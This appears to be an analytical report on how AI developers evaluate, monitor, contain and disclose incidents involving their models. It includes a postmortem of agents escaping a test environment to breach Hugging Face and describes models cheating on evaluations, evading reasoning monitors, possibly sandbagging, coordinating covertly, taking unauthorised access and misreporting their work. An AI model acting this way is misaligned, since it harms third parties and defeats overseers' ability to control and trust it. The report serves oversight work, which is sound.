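Testers who have seen everything a model did must still decide how to score it. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

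In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It usually scores cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

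Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the score is for. A company buying a model to write code reliably should count it as failure. But a director may want to know whether the model could get out of a test environment, and skill at exploiting bugs is part of that danger. The usual rule counts exploits as failures, so a model that exploits more bugs gets a lower score. Counting every exploit as a success is also wrong, because a model that cheats by finding the answer to a long task has not shown that it could do the task.

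METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct. But an executive could have accurately told the board "about 11 hours", and the directors could not have known that a different scoring rule gave a figure more than twenty times as high.

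### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. It can reveal that a model intends to cheat when its actions alone would look innocent. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that this monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, but several of those researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called the method "fragile".

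Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters and cannot easily adjust it for the monitor. In early 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested how well models could adjust their reasoning. They gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with extra instructions about the written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models followed those instructions in only 0.1% to about 15.4% of cases. At that point, a company could fairly have told its board that models had little control over their written reasoning.

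That assurance had weakened by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

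OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

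But a model is flagged only if it misbehaves and a monitor notices. Suppose, as an illustration, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 40. Astra gets half as many flags but misbehaves only a fifth less often. Flag counts may exaggerate the real improvement by much less, because OpenAI's monitors also examine what a model does, which is harder to disguise than what it writes. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, but the number of flags alone can't establish how much better, because OpenAI has also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

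In its report on Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. A board that sees fewer incidents therefore still needs to know how well the monitors detect planted misbehaviour.

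METR approved of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against the chain of thought. If training penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might stop writing about its plans and cheat anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers OpenAI is also adding, which inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These classifiers do not rely on the model writing down its plans, although they can also miss problems.

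Outside experts worried more about the industry's direction than about Astra itself. Several feared that other developers would copy and extend a design that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, until nobody could read models' reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

### From test results to a risk rating

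A system card has to condense all this into a few words, which can hide which part of the evidence has changed. OpenAI's overview of Astra reported that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, that it respected restrictions better than its predecessor, Sol, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor. An accident would require a model to be able to do damage, to try to, and not to be stopped in time. Astra was more capable of damage than Sol and probably harder to stop in time, but less likely to try. No test determines how to combine these differences into an overall risk, so OpenAI's decision that it could release the model with stronger protections was a judgement, though it may have been a reasonable one.

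A developer might rate the overall risk as "very low" for one model and "low" for the next. The newer model may behave worse, or it may behave equally well but be able to do more harm. It may also be no worse in either respect, and the developer may trust its tests less. Each case calls for a different response, such as more training, tighter restrictions or better tests, so a director who receives only the rating cannot tell what to ask for.

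The evidence behind a low rating also matters because Anthropic has doubts about some of it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report, models may recognise evaluations more consistently and understand the company's monitoring better than its researchers believe. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or on its own. Anthropic says that its methods of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. These doubts apply to a rating based mainly on good behaviour in tests. A rating based on the model's inability to do much harm is more robust, but only if the model performed as well as it could when the company measured its abilities.

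A developer can act on bad test results more easily than on good ones. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI needed to know only that the new model was worse than the old one to act on this, not the exact failure rate.

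### What a safety case adds

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had to combine different kinds of imperfect evidence, and one tool they use is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Developers writing a safety case have to state their conclusion, the steps that lead to it and the evidence for each step, whereas in a system card they can list forty test results and leave the reader to work out what they imply. Critics of a safety case can therefore see which step is weak.

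A developer might claim that a model will do no damage outside the company during a training run. It might argue that the model is unlikely to try to get out, that the sandbox would stop it if it tried, and that monitors would catch it if it got through. If each layer fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But a very capable model might be better at both getting through the sandbox and avoiding the monitors. If each of those two layers fails half the time when the model tries to get out, the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. A good safety case would have to argue explicitly that the layers fail independently, and a reviewer would probably want to check that argument first.

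On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their three pillars as alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of awareness at which they will block a run. They should also have their own models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the company's internal use of a finished model or its public release.

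IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would also give one to the board and to technical staff, so that not all vetoes belong to one level of management. He doubts that following every guideline would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and worries about relying on a list of known problems. A company can address every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody thought of, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

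In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want a wider rule requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, so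 the developer would again judge whether it had reached the threshold.

A safety case for a training run also has to cover what happens if something goes wrong during the run. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This guards against a person failing to respond, but only if someone has classified the alert as high-priority. thezvi would therefore count any attempt by a model to break its restrictions as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it, because a failed attempt may be the company's only warning.

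## How warnings stopped inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. In the previous seven weeks, people at OpenAI had noticed at least three signs that agents were doing things they should not have been able to do. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days, and the leaders responsible for incidents learned only part of what their colleagues had seen.

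Most of what is known about this comes from two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter blog post. CrowdStrike, a security firm working with OpenAI, helped validate the key findings, but METR (2026) left the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process out of its independent review. OpenAI dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, so it is fairly clear what people saw. But OpenAI reveals very little about what its staff were thinking, so their reasons for acting as they did mostly have to be inferred.

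### From late May to the restart of July 7

Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The message board was an internal software service where agents left notes asking one another for files and sharing discoveries. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work in isolation.

The team could presumably have stopped the runs it was watching, or asked someone who could. OpenAI's account leaves out which team it was, how it interpreted the activity and whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to interfere or report the information to superiors. That may be right, but OpenAI has confirmed only that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board in early July. Constantin (2026),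 in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "knew in late May". One team knew, but there is no evidence that the people who could have changed the company's plans also knew.

The May warning probably mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the breach. The company has since found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. If staff had stopped training in May, the model might have had less opportunity to learn this behaviour, whereas later repairs could change only its environment.

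On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", which is the clearest documented decision to let the agents continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as the staff's own decision, but OpenAI's word "advised" leaves open whether somebody else made it. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision.

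The agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service the day before and kept it for more than a week. Responders apparently did not discover this on June 27.

Late on July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. An alert on July 5 led responders to open a security incident, and they found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt version running. They also reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

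This was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, because the tests were already off and leaders only had to keep them off until they understood what the agents had been doing. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident were not aware of the message board or the importance of the agents' communication. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that the investigators' theory that day was wildly different from what the company knows now. Yet by that day, OpenAI's own responders had known about the message board for eight days.

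The repair soon failed, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. They had a new message board later that day. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get out, but the agent then found another way. A blocked attempt can be a useful warning, but OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between July 5 and July 19.

### The breach and its discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone at the company knew. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the test. Those researchers had the most direct reason to stop the breach, but as far as anyone knows,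 nobody told them about it.

Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 might have prompted somebody at OpenAI to make the connection. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on July 16.)

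By then, various people at OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet without permission, move through the internal network and take over a shared service. Anyone who knew all of this might have asked whether the agents were OpenAI's. The answer would have come too late to prevent the breach, but staff could have stopped the agents from attacking OpenAI's network, which they were still doing.

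OpenAI discovered the breach partly by luck, because the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. The two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

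Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. This seems too pessimistic, since Hugging Face had the server's name and could have traced it eventually, but OpenAI would then have learned about its agents' behaviour from the company they had attacked.

Shutting everything down also took longer than staff first believed. By July 23, they had reported that all work using the family of research models involved was shut down. On July 29, they found one more version of the model and shut it down too.

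### What "highly isolated" left out

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated". The company had turned off its product safeguards, so it was relying on that environment to contain the models.

A company that removes one layer of protection has more reason to watch the remaining layers. But OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests, so the agents with the fewest restrictions were also among the least closely watched.

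Better monitoring would not have been enough, however. On June 27, OpenAI's network monitoring tool raised an alert, and people investigated and identified the source, but the process broke down after that.

"Highly isolated" was a reasonable description of the design, since the agents had no direct access to the internet. But agents had been getting around the restrictions since late May, and some staff knew it. A director who heard the phrase in June would have learned what OpenAI had tried to build, but not whether it was working. In its August report, OpenAI still headed its description of the setup with the claim that such tests took place "in a secure environment".

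A more useful assurance would have included a dated record of escapes and attempted escapes. On June 30, an accurate assurance would have been that agents were not supposed to have direct internet access, that a team had seen some reach the internet in May, and that others were now moving through the internal network. Few directors would have accepted "highly isolated" as a summary of those facts.

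### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI may not have had a clear written rule for when staff must stop a test. It had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but in August it was still developing a framework to define which behaviours require escalation, and it promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or restore an activity. This suggests that the plan left these matters vague. Alternatively, a rule may have existed that staff did not apply, which would require a different remedy.

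Without a rule, the person who wants to stop a test usually has to justify it. This can be a bad default when a pause would do much less harm than the accident it might prevent. Suppose the company would lose three days of work by pausing a test and the equivalent of 300 days if there were an escape. If the pause would prevent the escape, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 3/300, or 1%.

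Most individual alerts probably fall below such a threshold, and a company that stopped for all of them would rarely finish a test. But by the time the on-call staff gave their advice on June 27, responders had confirmed that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and moving through the network. It is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of serious trouble below 1% after that, although the staff may well have thought any trouble would stay inside OpenAI.

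Knowing where the activity came from may even have reassured them. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to exploit weaknesses in software, so some suspicious activity was to be expected. The same activity from an unknown outsider would surely have caused more alarm. But knowing that the activity came from a hacking test did not show that it was staying within the test.

Staff had also become used to models cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by a method nobody intended, as a long-standing problem that all current leading language models share. It says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who regularly sees models take shortcuts might easily have dismissed the message board as another shortcut. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because OpenAI has not published what the May team thought it was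 looking at.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how people get used to such signs. On January 28, 1986, seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, analysed it and concluded the risk was acceptable. The flights continued, until damage that the design was supposed to rule out seemed almost ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules rather than knowingly breaking them.

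OpenAI's case fits only in part. Its staff also saw something the design was supposed to rule out, and let the work continue. But NASA and its contractor had reviewed the seals for years, and engineers argued against launching the night before the accident. At OpenAI everything happened within about seven weeks, different groups seem to have seen different parts of the problem, and there is no public record of anyone objecting. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits better. By this she meant that an organisation's structure can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

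On July 5 and 6, the responders treated the incident as a compromised server, which is how it could look to a security engineer. They closed the route the agents had used, revoked credentials and notified the developer. An expert on model behaviour might have wondered why agents in separate tests were cooperating at all, and whether they would look for another way to do so. OpenAI concluded that incidents of this kind do not always fit the usual safety or security categories and can need several specialist teams.

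The rebuild also cleared the message board. The responders had preserved the old storage, but the most visible sign of the problem disappeared from the running system just as OpenAI was about to restart the tests. A clean server would have been decent evidence that the repair had worked if the fault had been in the server alone, but it was much weaker evidence because the agents had already learned to communicate through the server.

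Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed too, but no published evidence shows it did. OpenAI wrote in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so it recognised the trade-off by then. The quick restart is consistent with such pressure, but also with engineers restoring a service many colleagues relied on, once they believed they had fixed it. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish who asked for the restart, who approved it and whether anyone suggested waiting.

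### Whether the new rules would have worked

In August, OpenAI announced that the monitors of its models' reasoning would feed into a round-the-clock alert system, which aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the discovery of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. A separate 30-minute limit starts after the page, and when it expires, staff should pause the activity unless they have ruled out a real problem. OpenAI is also working on a tool that would stop all tests of a given type at once.

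These limits would probably have helped on July 19. Thirty minutes to notify someone and thirty more to decide would have meant a pause by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. However, OpenAI announced the limits for alerts from its reasoning monitors, and the July 19 alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. The company would have to apply the limits to both.

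The rule would have made an even greater difference on June 27, because it reverses the burden of proof. The on-call staff advised that nothing required them to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but their own investigation had confirmed the activity. They would therefore have had to pause the test if the alert counted as one of the most severe. The rule's effect depends heavily on how OpenAI classifies alerts, and staff under pressure might be tempted to underrate an inconvenient one.

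But the restart on July 7 was a different kind of mistake, which a rule about when to pause would not have prevented because the tests were already off. OpenAI has promised to clarify who approves restoring an activity, but it also needs to decide what that person must know first. They should at least have a written explanation of the cause, agreed by the security team and the people who train the model. In July, drafting such an explanation might have brought the message board to the leaders' attention.

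More monitoring would also not have fixed the problem in May, because people had already noticed the behaviour. OpenAI plans an escalation procedure for such cases that covers warnings from employees and automated monitors. The planned triggers include attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents, almost exactly what the May team saw. The plan is therefore more reassuring about a repeat of this incident than about one that looks different.

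Escalation rules matter more if containment remains unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, some agents will escape again, and the damage will depend heavily on how quickly someone stops them.

### Hindsight or a lack of oversight

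OpenAI accepted more blame in its August blog post than in its August technical report. In the report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it changed "could" to "should" and added that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the incident. OpenAI did not say in either document that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, although Constantin's headline attributed that claim to the company. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but OpenAI did not claim that it would have.

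Critics have been less forgiving. The day after OpenAI's first statement, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought the company was wrongly blaming the technology. CyberScoop summarised OpenAI's own conclusion in August as a failure of alignment as much as of security, whereas IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised how people responded. Mowshowitz thinks the failure to act on the message board and pass the news upward was the worst of all, and calls it "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture".

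OpenAI's appeal to hindsight deserves some weight. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how clearly the early signs pointed to it. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so staff had no earlier example to learn from. Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many they had rightly dismissed.

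On June 27, the staff could see that agents were communicating and moving around in ways the environment was supposed to prevent, though nobody could have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face. Even if letting the test run was defensible, telling the leaders about it would have taken only a few minutes. The threshold for passing on a warning should be far lower than the threshold for stopping a test, so failing to pass one on is harder to excuse.

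Mowshowitz had believed that OpenAI's leaders knew about the message board when they restarted the tests, which he found astonishing. The August report changed his mind about who knew, but he was no less alarmed. The corrected version may well be worse for a board of directors, because directors can question a leader who knowingly took a bad risk. But on July 7, OpenAI's leaders could have sincerely told the directors that they had found and fixed the problem.

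## How long outsiders waited to be told of incidents

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Several other organisations whose systems AI agents entered or misused in 2026 noticed nothing and could not respond until the developer told them. How long they waited depended on the detection delay (the time the developer took to notice the incident) and the disclosure delay (the time it then took to tell those affected or the public).

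The table below gives dates for other incidents of 2026. Where a developer gave only a month, the delay is a range. The disclosure delay is measured to the first notice to those affected, or to publication if the date of that notice is missing. A cell is empty if the sources don't give the date or enough information to calculate the delay.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
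|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | by August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | up to 55 days | at least 29 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | July 24 | July 27 (two of the three reached) | July 30 | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | | September 9 | 182–242 days | 9–39 days |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | late September | October 8 | October 9 | 4–5 months for the earliest | about 1–2 weeks |
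| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote data | | | October 8 | October 9 (state unnamed), October 25 (named) | | |
| Google: outside test | May | | | September | | |

In every case with enough dates to compare, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to report it. Philadelphia's police were told after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know for the first 72. A board that asks only how quickly the company reports incidents after noticing them will therefore miss most of the delay.

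OpenAI found the Medicare incident, and Anthropic found its first three incidents, by searching old records. Both searches followed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's statement of July 21. If Hugging Face had not noticed and announced the breach, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

### The Medicare portal

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

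Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19.

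The Australian government has usually said that OpenAI's email came 84 days after the breach. That count runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the agent got in early on June 19 and the email arrived early on September 10, 83 days later. The difference hardly matters for judging OpenAI, but time zones make this kind of error easy, and a day matters more for legal deadlines, some of which are only three days long.

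The more serious part of the delay is the period of at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented the incident, when it knew about a flaw in a government server and the agency did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and the agency had no particular reason to look for it. Staff took the portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September. By Marles's account, Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, but if OpenAI could arrange that meeting, it could presumably also have telephoned Australia's cyber security agency.

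OpenAI has since admitted shortcomings, including at a hearing in Sydney on October 6. In an account summarised by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a detailed report, but should have shared its early results without waiting. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

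The government was also responsible for at least part of the delay between September 10 and the public announcement on September 23. It took nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Officials also had their own reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. Information Age quotes the agency's chief information security officer as planning to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without mutual consent.

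On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", under which the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Publishing such cases more slowly is reasonable, because an early public report could point attackers to a flaw that the victim has not repaired. But that risk is also a reason to tell the victim first, and slower publication should not delay private notice.

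### What Anthropic found, and when

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much faster response once the company started looking. Staff began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, on July 23. They stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model in a hacking exercise had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had not reached one of the three, and the other two had not detected the access.

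The review covered 141,006 runs but was incomplete. Anthropic later said its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, earlier than the first three. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

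Anthropic's July count of three incidents was accurate for the records it had searched, but a director who heard it might easily have taken it for the total. It would have been useful to know which records the search had left out. Those came to light only during preparation for an outside review.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of milder cases, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

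*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no homicide investigator received it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

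Anthropic had also unintentionally submitted visa applications to the US State Department. A model being tested sent one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them.

The October dates are suspiciously close together. Anthropic found the police tip on September 28, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that dates the discovery of the government incidents to late September. Anthropic told the police on October 7, the State Department and Georgia on October 8, and the public on October 9. Perhaps the investigations all finished that week, but it seems at least as likely that Anthropic timed the notices to its publication date. If so, the police had to wait for a report that was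 mostly about other people's systems.

In the Georgia case, Claude retrieved aggregate vote counts for an internal statistics project. CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say* reports that the model requested a digital access token without being told to and did not enter the voter registration system. Anthropic's October 9 report did not name the state. The public learned it was Georgia only on October 25, when Anthropic confirmed the case to Reuters after Axios broke the story (*Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*, 2026).

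Anthropic was not solely responsible for that wait. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* cites one unnamed person's claim that the White House urged Georgia to disclose the incident sooner and that the state did not. An affected organisation may prefer silence, especially a few weeks before an election. That is a good reason to let the organisation help decide when to publish, but it gives the developer no reason to delay telling the organisation itself.

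### When a contractor runs the test

Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers, supplied the environments in all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. It was also the outside testing firm in Google's May test and in a case at Meta in August. Google confirmed its case only in September, after a newspaper had reported it, so the public waited at least three months after the test. The table omits Meta's case because a delay can't be calculated from a single month.

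Responsibility can become unclear in this arrangement because each company may assume that the other has done a check that both could do. In Anthropic's account, Anthropic supplied the model and wrote instructions telling it that it had no internet access, while Irregular supplied the machines, which did have access. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew of the open connection until the July review. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests and read the logs more carefully afterwards.

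Splitting the work between a contractor and a developer also splits the information needed to detect an incident. The contractor knows how it configured the network, while the developer is better placed to recognise strange behaviour in its own model. Someone has to compare the network's configuration with the model's behaviour to notice that a supposedly offline model is attacking a real company. In the January incident, nobody did so for at least six months.

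When an outside partner runs a developer's model, the developer's board relies on an assurance that its own executives have partly taken from that partner. A contract could settle in advance who tests the isolation before each run, who watches the logs, who can stop the run, and who must tell a victim and within how many hours. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right attitude, because Anthropic chose to run the model without its usual safeguards. It now also requires outside partners to meet set standards before they run unreleased models without those safeguards.

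Sharing a contractor with other developers creates a further risk. If Irregular makes the same mistake in tests for three developers, all three boards can receive the same false assurance, and comparing results would only make them more confident. The available accounts don't establish that Google's and Meta's cases had the same cause as Anthropic's, but the shared supplier should have prompted each company to check as soon as the first one reported trouble.

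A tester can also tell the public about an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute, a government body, reported the incident itself on August 4. A commercial contractor is less free to do this because the developer is its customer.

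### What developers have to report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury
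- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

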